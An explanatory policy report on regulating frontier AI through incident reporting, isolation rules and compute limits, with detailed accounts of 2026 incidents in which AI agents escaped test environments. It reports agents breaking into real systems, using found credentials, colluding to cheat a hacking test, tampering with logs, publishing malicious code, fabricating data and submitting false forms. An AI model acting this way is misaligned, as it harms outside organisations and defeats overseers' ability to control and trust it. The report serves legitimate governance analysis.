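# Incident reporting, sandboxing rules and compute restrictions as ways to regulate frontier AI

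## What the rules are meant to prevent and where each one acts

Frontier AI regulation consists of the laws, orders and official guidance that govern companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments that want to limit the harm from these models can regulate how developers work, by requiring them to report incidents to an authority and to isolate the systems they train and test from the outside world. They can also regulate computing power, through a compute cap (a legal ceiling on how much a developer may use) or a construction pause (a temporary ban on approving or building new data centers). These four instruments act at different moments in a model's life, and one that works well against one danger may do nothing about another.

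### The basic terms

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, using vast amounts of text and practice tasks. The trained weights are in effect a very large file, and anyone who copies it and has enough chips can run the model.

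Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as one addition or one multiplication). It appeals to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and puts heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Other proposals set the threshold in dollars. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would cover systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and would also apply a revenue test, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu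 Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

A chatbot writes text for a person to read, while an agent takes actions. The most useful official definition of an agent is in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA. It defines an agent as a system that receives information from its environment and acts on its own in pursuit of a specified goal. An agent typically consists of a model plus "scaffolding", ordinary software that gives the model tools such as a browser or a terminal, and it may contain several sub-agents. The document uses the term "SI agent" for any AI agent, regardless of how capable it is, because President Trump has ordered the executive branch to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as The Straits Times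 reports in *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026).

Agents can practise in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that keeps whatever runs inside it from affecting anything outside. An agent can then try to break into a mock server without endangering a real one. Few useful sandboxes are sealed completely, since many tasks require the agent to download software or consult an outside service. Developers can limit this access with a network allowlist, which specifies the only outside addresses the sandbox may contact. Another weak point is credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that give their holder access to a system. An agent that finds one can use it wherever the network lets it connect. Isolation rules are legal requirements on sandboxes, network access and credentials.

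### Five stages in the life of a model

| Stage | What happens | Instrument that acts here |
|---|---|---|
| Building the data center | Builders put up the halls, power supply and cooling for the chips | Construction pause |
| Training | The developer runs the chips to produce the weights | Compute cap, isolation rules |
| Testing and internal use | Staff and outside evaluators probe the model, and employees put it to work | Isolation rules |
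| Release | Customers get access | None of the four directly |
| Harm to outsiders | People or organisations outside the developer suffer damage | Incident reporting, which can also cover failures at earlier stages |

A construction pause acts earliest. It reduces the computing power that will exist some years from now but leaves developers free to use every data center already running. It is also the bluntest rule, because it applies equally to chips that train new models and chips that answer customers' requests.

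A compute cap acts closer to the model itself. It can limit a single training run or the total compute that one developer holds or uses, which also covers testing and internal use. Either way, it limits compute as a proxy for capability, and the proxy gets worse with time because more efficient algorithms let developers reach a given level of capability with less compute each year. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the House of Representatives, would allow the government's AI standards center to make developers keep to bounds on how fast capabilities grow, or "on inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is an obvious candidate for such an input.

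Isolation rules apply when a model is already capable but has not yet been released to the public. During this period, testers often ask the model to hack things to find out the worst it can do, and employees may already be using it to write code for its successor. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend voluntary practices for this period, including giving agents access only to what the task requires, discarding infrastructure after one use, and sending any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway. The agencies advise developers to design on the assumption that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

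The AI Kill Switch Act shows most clearly how much the choice of stage matters. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. But it covers only systems that an operator offers to third parties, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). As Broadband Breakfast points out, the breach began inside such a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill as worded would therefore probably not have covered the breach that prompted it. Drafters are likely to make this mistake if they assume that danger begins at release.

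Other instruments apply at release, mainly government review before a model reaches customers. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a House bill that would give the NSA 30 days, extendable by another 30, to examine a model before deployment. Such reviews may complement the four instruments, but they come too late to prevent problems during training.

Incident reporting is the only one of the four that starts from a failure. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, defines it as formal notification to a designated government body, as distinct from the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. A report cannot undo the event it describes, but it can help people contain the event faster and prompt other developers and regulators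 to make changes. Failures can occur before a model has passed through all five stages. For example, an agent in training with a working internet connection can harm a stranger months before anyone can buy access to it.

### Four kinds of harm

The harm that has driven most of the 2026 debate is an agent breaching its limits. The agent leaves the sandbox or uses a credential it has found without being told to, perhaps because that is the shortest way to finish the task. Isolation rules address this harm directly by reducing the ways out and the damage an agent can do once it is out, whatever the reason for its behaviour.

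Deliberate misuse looks similar to the victim, but it happens because a person wants the damage and the model does what that person asks, such as breaking into a company's network or helping with a biological weapon. The defence depends largely on the model refusing such requests and the developer controlling who gets access. A sandbox around the training process contributes little once the model is on sale. Compute restrictions could help indirectly by limiting how capable the misuser's model is, and other developers could learn from incident reports which safeguards had failed.

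Someone who steals a model's weights can remove its refusals and run it on any suitable hardware, outside the developer's control, and no later rule on the developer will bring the file back. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI policy, considers it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. He offers no evidence for this in the piece, so it is best read as an informed worry. An AI agent could also copy the weights out without a human intruder, and NIST, NSA and CISA ask developers to pay particular attention to channels that would allow this. Some isolation measures therefore guard against both theft and escape.

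The remaining harm is capability growing faster than the means to control it. It is harder to legislate for because it is a trend, with no specific date and at first no victim to notify. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, said in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors, adds to this concern. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, from Common Dreams, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in November 2026 a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to develop a more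 advanced one. He also said that Anthropic had delayed the first phase of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend).

Compute caps and construction pauses rest mostly on this fourth worry, and people who take it seriously disagree about what follows from it. Wiblin thinks that without extra time to test models, the more likely outcome is a superintelligent system that is misaligned and able to hide it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues accept that rapid progress towards automated AI research has empirical support, but find it less clear how much such automation would accelerate capabilities or whether it would pose severe risks. They cite broad bans on new data centers as an example of poorly reasoned policy. The disagreement is partly about speed and partly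 about whether the restrictions target the right thing. Someone could believe that AI research is accelerating dangerously and still doubt that stopping data center construction is a sensible way to slow it.

### Control incidents and cybersecurity incidents

Most existing reporting duties in computing concern cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or the information on it is the target. An agent that breaches its limits doesn't fit this pattern well, because the AI system is the source of the incident. NIST, NSA and CISA therefore define a separate category called a control incident, in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator has imposed to define the task or preserve human oversight.

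A case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 shows why the category is useful. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how the company had a model fill in a practice copy of a US government form during testing. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. A duty to report only compromised systems would not have covered this episode, even though the model had crossed from a test into a live government process.

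Under the definition, the limits may be implicit, so a developer cannot avoid it by saying that it never expressly forbade the live website. A breach counts even if it stays inside the company's own network and harms no outsider. The action need not involve hacking. The agencies' examples include moving physical machinery and making payments without authorisation. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If a criminal hides commands in a web page and an agent obeys them (a prompt injection), the agencies treat what follows as instructed, and so not as the primary cause of a control incident. A law that used this wording would leave hijacked agents to ordinary cybersecurity rules.

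The two categories overlap, and the Hugging Face breach appears to fit both, since OpenAI's agents were the source and Hugging Face's systems were the target. The breach also shows that the definition is open to dispute. OpenAI said the evaluation prompted its models to pursue advanced exploitation, and a company in that position could argue about how far its instruction extended. The meaning of "significant" is also debatable, and under a voluntary scheme the developer decides both questions itself.

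The agencies define both a control incident and a near miss, which is an event that caused no incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An agent that finds a working credential and does not use it might qualify as a near miss. NIST may use the wider division in its general guidance. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the institute is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

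### The position in December 2026

The choice among these rules became a political issue in 2026 because agents escaped from tests at leading developers, the heads of those companies then called for slower development, and voters were already uneasy. In an AP-NORC poll that September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. In the November midterms, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers, and 56% in one exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

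Federal policy in early December still relied on voluntary commitments. The White House has told developers to disclose incidents immediately. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that six companies that signed an accord with President Trump in September have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Three substantial bills would go further and create a regulator with power to block dangerous models, but AP found no clear consensus on which ideas could reach a final law. Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so a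 binding federal rule needs either Trump's signature or a good number of Republican votes.

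## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents left their test environments

In most of the control incidents that developers disclosed in 2026, a model being trained or tested could reach more of the outside world than its task required, and it interfered with systems whose owners had no part in the test. Some incidents involved a misconfiguration, meaning that a barrier the testers believed was in place did not exist. Others involved excess access, where the testers knowingly gave the agent a broader connection or permission than it needed. Nearly all involved missing monitoring, as nobody was watching closely enough to stop the agent in time. An incident can have several of these causes, and the best-known one also involved a previously unknown software flaw.

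### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can hack, on models with reduced safeguards. The models communicated through channels they had no permission to use, gained internet access, and compromised parts of both OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal-only research model comparable in scale to the company's GPT-5.6 Sol.

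The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), about 1,200 agents, each in a separate sandbox, were using an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours they had a universal way to cheat on ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking. They then spent days working together on ways to make the scoring software accept the cheat. They also tried to tamper with logs, so a developer's records may be unreliable after an incident.

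The unknown software flaw explains how the agents got out, but not why they could carry on for days. Agents in separate sandboxes should not have been able to exchange messages, so they seem to have had too much access to shared infrastructure. Monitoring also failed. OpenAI's August technical report concludes that the guardrails in its commercial products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts that, weeks earlier, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour began more than two months before the breach, and that OpenAI concluded alignment had failed as much as security had.

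The outside investigation covered only part of that history. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The web version of the investigators' report, Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), gives the scope as 26 June to 13 July. Either way, the investigation did not cover May or most of June, when the behaviour would probably have been easiest to stop. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions, so the weakness is the narrow scope rather than censorship. METR has since called for fuller investigations that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root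 cause investigations* reports that METR thinks such work could take weeks or months.

Hugging Face responded to the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the sequence from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. After an internal investigation, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have some credentials revoked and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI realised only then that it was behind the attack. It disclosed the breach publicly on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) notes that OpenAI later also reported limited use of four accounts on services outside the two companies.

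### The Medicare statistics portal

The agent that broke into an Australian government portal in June had web access by design, so it did not have to escape from a test environment. OpenAI trains and tests its models on research questions that they are supposed to answer from published statistics. According to OpenAI's account, relayed in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the company had asked an experimental, internal-only model about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, and the model lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

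The agent first tried, without success, to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and texts, places the break-in between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian eastern time. The agent ran commands on the server, wrote files of its own and retrieved internal files. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that these included anyone's medical records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, described the impact as "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

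The main causes were excessive access and a lack of monitoring. An agent that only needed published tables could send commands to any server that would accept them, and nobody at OpenAI noticed for weeks. The Australian government did not notice either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted the government's investigation to find out why.

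OpenAI had already seen a milder version of this behaviour. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists six incidents that the company published on 16 September, with their discovery dates. On 25 May, less than four weeks before the Medicare breach, OpenAI found that a model answering a routine question about earnings in a California county had used an exposed key without authorisation. When the model still couldn't get the figures, it made some up and presented them as data from the source. It's unclear whether anyone at OpenAI saw the use of the key as a warning about break-ins, but the two incidents closely resemble each other. In both, an ordinary research question led a model to use access that nobody had granted it.

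OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, during a review of old training and evaluation runs that it began after the Hugging Face incident. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. The company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It sent the email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where the agency's staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. Some of the delay was on Australia's side, since the agency took until 15 September to confirm the vulnerability and take the portal offline, and the prime minister's office heard on 19 September.

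The email was also wrong, or at least incomplete. In it, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and Australian officials repeated this in a briefing for their minister on 18 September. But OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Marles initially called the models' interactions with the websites of three other Australian bodies "entirely normal", but OpenAI later said its agents had found an exposed access key to a Victorian health reporting system and used it to retrieve configuration details and aggregate survey results. OpenAI added that it was unclear how much of this was meant to be public.

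### Anthropic's tests with Irregular

The Hugging Face disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models had broken into the systems of three real organisations across six of those runs. The tests used environments from Irregular, a company that builds and helps run security evaluations for AI developers.

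All three incidents began with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic's prompt told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In the most serious incident, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the remaining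 incident, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application.

The main cause was misconfiguration, and a lack of monitoring let it persist. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have revealed the problem sooner. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher at Aikido Security, told Fortune (2026) that the apparent lack of real-time monitoring was concerning, but he found it encouraging that Anthropic had reviewed its records and disclosed the findings quickly.

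Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because its models had good reason to think the targets were fictional. This is persuasive for much of what happened, but less so for Opus 4.7. In all four of its runs, the model eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 correctly reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack, but then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. Only the research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns against reading much into a comparison of three isolated cases.

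The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. Without the review they would probably never have known that an AI agent had broken in.

### Forms sent to the State Department and the Philadelphia police

In October, Anthropic disclosed a milder group of cases that involved little or no hacking. In one example, a model filed visa forms on the State Department's live website instead of a practice copy. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* adds that the practice copy sometimes failed by itself and sometimes was closed by the model by accident. The harm to the department was slight. Anthropic discovered these incidents in late September, according to a White House statement quoted in Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

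The tip to the Philadelphia police came from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model tried example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and one page asked for information about an unsolved murder. On 18 July, Claude submitted a message saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. Anthropic believes, based on the transcript, that the model was producing sample content and was not trying to deceive anyone.

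The police website flagged the message as spam, and it never reached an investigator. Anthropic itself found the message on 28 September. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that the police department still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

In both cases, the cause is best described as giving the models too much access. The testers let models practise on live websites and relied on instructions to prevent problems. In the Philadelphia test, the instructions prohibited logging in or sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. In another evaluation, Anthropic asked Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission, but the model submitted several times anyway because it expected a further confirmation page.

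The same disclosure describes a case from internal use rather than training or testing. A researcher at Anthropic was using Mythos 5 for ordinary work when the model queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. Few of the disclosed cases come from internal use, perhaps because employees' everyday use gets less scrutiny than tests do.

### Google, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute

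Cases at Google and Meta, which reportedly also arose in tests run with Irregular, are much harder to use as evidence. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, from the Ukrainian outlet bzh.life, reports that Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies on its own during cybersecurity testing in May 2026, and calls this the first known case of its kind. But Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April, so Google's can only have been first under a narrower definition. Some accounts say Google took about four months to confirm the case, but that figure is unconfirmed and is weaker evidence than a delay calculated from two known dates.

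Even less information is available about Meta. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* lists Meta, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI among companies that reported similar incidents "months after the fact". This supports the general point that disclosure is slow, but it doesn't establish what went wrong in Meta's case or who was harmed.

The case involving the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is different because AISI is a government body that tests frontier models, not a developer. The reported figure is 122 test runs, which may amount to fewer than 122 incidents. Four of Anthropic's six runs, for example, hit the same company, and Anthropic counts them as one incident. According to Dubach, OpenAI has said that incidents involving AISI and Irregular were separate from the Hugging Face breach.

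### When each party found out

The table uses Australian time for the Medicare case. "Not established" means that there is no reliable date to put in the cell.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When the affected party or government heard | Delay from the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 7–13 July (main period under investigation) | By 21 July | Hugging Face had already responded; it learned of OpenAI's role by 21 July | At most 14 days |
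| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Up to 54 days to notice, 83 to notify |
| Anthropic, three organisations | Earliest in April | 24 July | 27 July for two; Anthropic was still trying to reach the third on 30 July | For the earliest, 85–114 days to notice, then 3 more to notify |
| Anthropic, visa forms | Not established | Late September | By 9 October | Not established |
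| Anthropic, Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 72 days to notice, 81 to notify |
| Google, three companies | May | Not established | Not established | About four months to confirmation (unconfirmed) |
| Meta | Not established | Not established | Not established | "Months" |
| UK AISI, 122 runs | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

The figure of 72 days for the police tip is correct, but it covers only the time until Anthropic noticed. The police heard nine days later. For the Medicare breach, Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives 84 days because it combines a US date for the breach (18 June) with an Australian date for the email (10 September). In either country's time zone, the gap is 83 days. One day hardly matters here, but it would if a law set a deadline of 24 or 72 hours, so drafters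 should specify a time zone.

In each case where the dates allow a comparison, the developer took longer to notice the incident than to tell anyone about it afterwards. The developer took 72 days to notice the police tip and nine more to tell anyone, and in the Medicare case it took about 54 days and then 29. A reporting deadline that starts when the developer becomes aware of an incident would not have shortened the longer part of each delay. Anthropic contacted its July victims within three days of identifying the incidents, but the earliest incident had been over for about three months by then.

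### What the set leaves out

There is no reliable total of incidents in 2026 because each organisation counts them differently. Anthropic grouped its July cases by the organisation that Claude broke into. OpenAI grouped the cases in the reports it published in September by type of behaviour, so 27 altered task summaries appear as a single incident. Plotting incidents by date can also mislead, because some entries are dated by when a company disclosed an incident rather than when it happened. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists the Opus 4.7 break-in on its *Claude* page under 30 July, the day Anthropic published its account, although Anthropic had halted all its cyber evaluations a week earlier.

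The set also includes only cases that somebody chose to disclose, most of which developers found by searching for them. OpenAI and Anthropic both began their reviews because of the Hugging Face attack, which the victim had responded to on its own. If the victim had missed it, several of the other cases might still be unknown. A developer that has never searched its old logs will appear to have a clean record, and a comparison based on disclosed cases would penalise the companies that searched hardest. Outsiders sometimes find cases too. The research lab Transluce recorded a crude, unsuccessful attack on the US Department of Education's website by agents presumably linked to OpenAI, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. But in most cases in the set, the victims noticed nothing or, like the Philadelphia police, saw only spam.

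Nobody can therefore calculate from these cases how often agents breach their limits. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are about one in 23,500, but that rate covers only the breaches its reviewers recognised in one company's cyber evaluations over a particular period. OpenAI says its six September reports do not indicate how common such behaviour is across its models (Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*). One of the six took place in October 2025, about eleven months before the public heard of it, so more incidents from 2026 will probably come to light in 2027.

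None of the cases caused mass casualties, and the known harm consists of intrusions, stolen credentials, exposed data and wasted official time. The cases are good evidence of how test environments fail and how long developers take to notice, but much weaker evidence about the catastrophes that motivate compute caps. Optimists can point out that agents caused little lasting damage even with poor isolation and almost no live monitoring, while pessimists can reply that the targets happened to be a statistics portal and a tip form, and that a more capable model with the same access might reach something more important. There are too few cases to settle this disagreement, because they cover only a few months and the worst outcomes would be rare.

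## Drafting a duty to report incidents

In the 2026 cases with known dates, developers took weeks or months to notice an incident, and some then took weeks more to tell anyone. The most visible difference between American state laws on incident reporting is the deadline, which ranges from 72 hours to 15 days. The definition of a reportable incident is almost identical across these laws, but it matters more than the deadline because California officials concluded that it didn't cover the Hugging Face breach. A new law that copied this definition and shortened the deadline would speed up reporting only for kinds of incident that nobody has publicly recorded yet.

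### The texts and their status

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is the model for the other states and has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act reached its final form when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

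Illinois followed with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*). The start date of its reporting duty is less clear. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists incident reporting among the duties that start on 1 January 2028. But the bill attaches that date to the safety framework and the annual audit, and its reporting section gives no start date, so a cautious developer would prepare earlier.

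Two bills in the House of Representatives would create a federal duty to report incidents. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that Representative Jay Obernolte and colleagues from both parties introduced H.R. 9925 on 23 July. It went to committee the same day, and no later action had been recorded by early September. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026) presents it as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of rules, so the bill could displace the state duties. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), or H.R. 9477, is a narrower bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas. Both bills will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, though their sponsors can reintroduce them.

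The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) gives the deadlines in Article 73 of the Act as 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm. That article covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment. The Act puts general-purpose models that carry systemic risk in a separate tier (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*), so the Article 73 deadlines may not apply to a frontier developer.

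The White House's demand for immediate disclosure creates no legal duty unless a statute, a contract or a binding order backs it, and federal policy in early December still relied on voluntary commitments. The demand is useful to a drafter mainly as evidence of what the administration might accept in a law.

| Text | Event that triggers a report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
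| California SB 53 | "Critical safety incident", of four kinds | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Same definition | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent risk | Enacted, in force from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same definition | 72 hours from a reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent risk | Enacted; start of the reporting duty unclear, 2028 on one reading |
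| EU AI Act, Article 73 | "Serious incident", defined by the harm done | 2, 10 or 15 days | Enacted in 2024; general-purpose models have a separate tier |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | "Critical safety incident", of four kinds, three of which need no harm | 72 hours | Bill; in committee at the last recorded action |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | Certain dangerous incidents, including attempts to evade human oversight | 7 days from discovery | Bill, introduced in June |
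| White House demand | Incidents | Immediately | A demand, with no statute of its own |

### Who must report

The state laws put the duty on any frontier developer, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The duty applies regardless of revenue, but in New York and Illinois the penalties apply only to large frontier developers, those that meet the $500 million revenue test. A well-funded start-up with little revenue would therefore have a duty to report but face no fine for ignoring it. This may be deliberate leniency towards small companies. If it isn't, the drafter should apply the duty and the penalties to the same developers.

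A law can also limit the duty by location. The RAISE Act covers only models developed or operated at least partly in New York, while SB 53 has no such limit, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). New York also exempts universities that do academic research on AI.

The compute threshold applies to the model as well as to the company. Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police, is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and if its training used fewer than 10^26 operations, nothing it does can count as a critical safety incident. California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents involving smaller models but do not require it. A compute threshold for models seems poorly suited to agents, because the harm an agent can do depends heavily on its tools and network access. A drafter could use the threshold only to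 decide which companies are covered, and require those companies to report incidents involving any of their models.

These laws do not require outside evaluators to report incidents, because evaluators do not train the models. The reporting duty therefore does not cover Irregular, whose misunderstanding with Anthropic let Claude reach the internet. A simple remedy is to require evaluators to tell the developer about an incident immediately, and to count the developer's reporting deadline from then.

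Victims can choose to report incidents, since all three states must provide a channel for members of the public. California already has one. The *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) links to a portal that accepts confidential reports from both the public and developers. The office must review developers' reports but need not read the public's. Hugging Face noticed the attack on it before OpenAI understood its own role, so reports from affected organisations deserve the same compulsory review as developers' reports.

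### What event triggers the duty

A critical safety incident in California, New York and Illinois is any of these:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

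The threshold for "catastrophic risk" is also high. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

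If a foreign intelligence service copied a developer's weights, California's theft clause would not require the developer to report it until someone was hurt. By then the thieves could have been running the model for months. Theft of weights is about the clearest case for a reporting trigger that requires no harm, because it is a definite event and cannot be reversed.

The 24-hour rule has a similar gap. It applies when a developer discovers that "a critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only once it has caused death or injury. An agent that got into a hospital's systems and was about to cause deaths would therefore not trigger the rule, unless it had also deceived its developer in the way the deception clause describes. Drafters can avoid this by applying the emergency deadline to any event that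 endangers life, rather than only to critical safety incidents.

The EU's definition also depends mostly on harm that has already happened. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The definition has no equivalent of California's deception clause, but it can apply to one seriously injured person or a breach of rights, whereas California's catastrophic-harm clause requires dozens of casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

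The federal bills rely less on harm as a trigger for reporting. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum commentary on the FRONTIER Act, counts four independent triggers, three of which require no harm. It adds that an earlier draft set a 15-day deadline. Moran's bill covers models that try to evade human oversight, according to the business news site PYMNTS.

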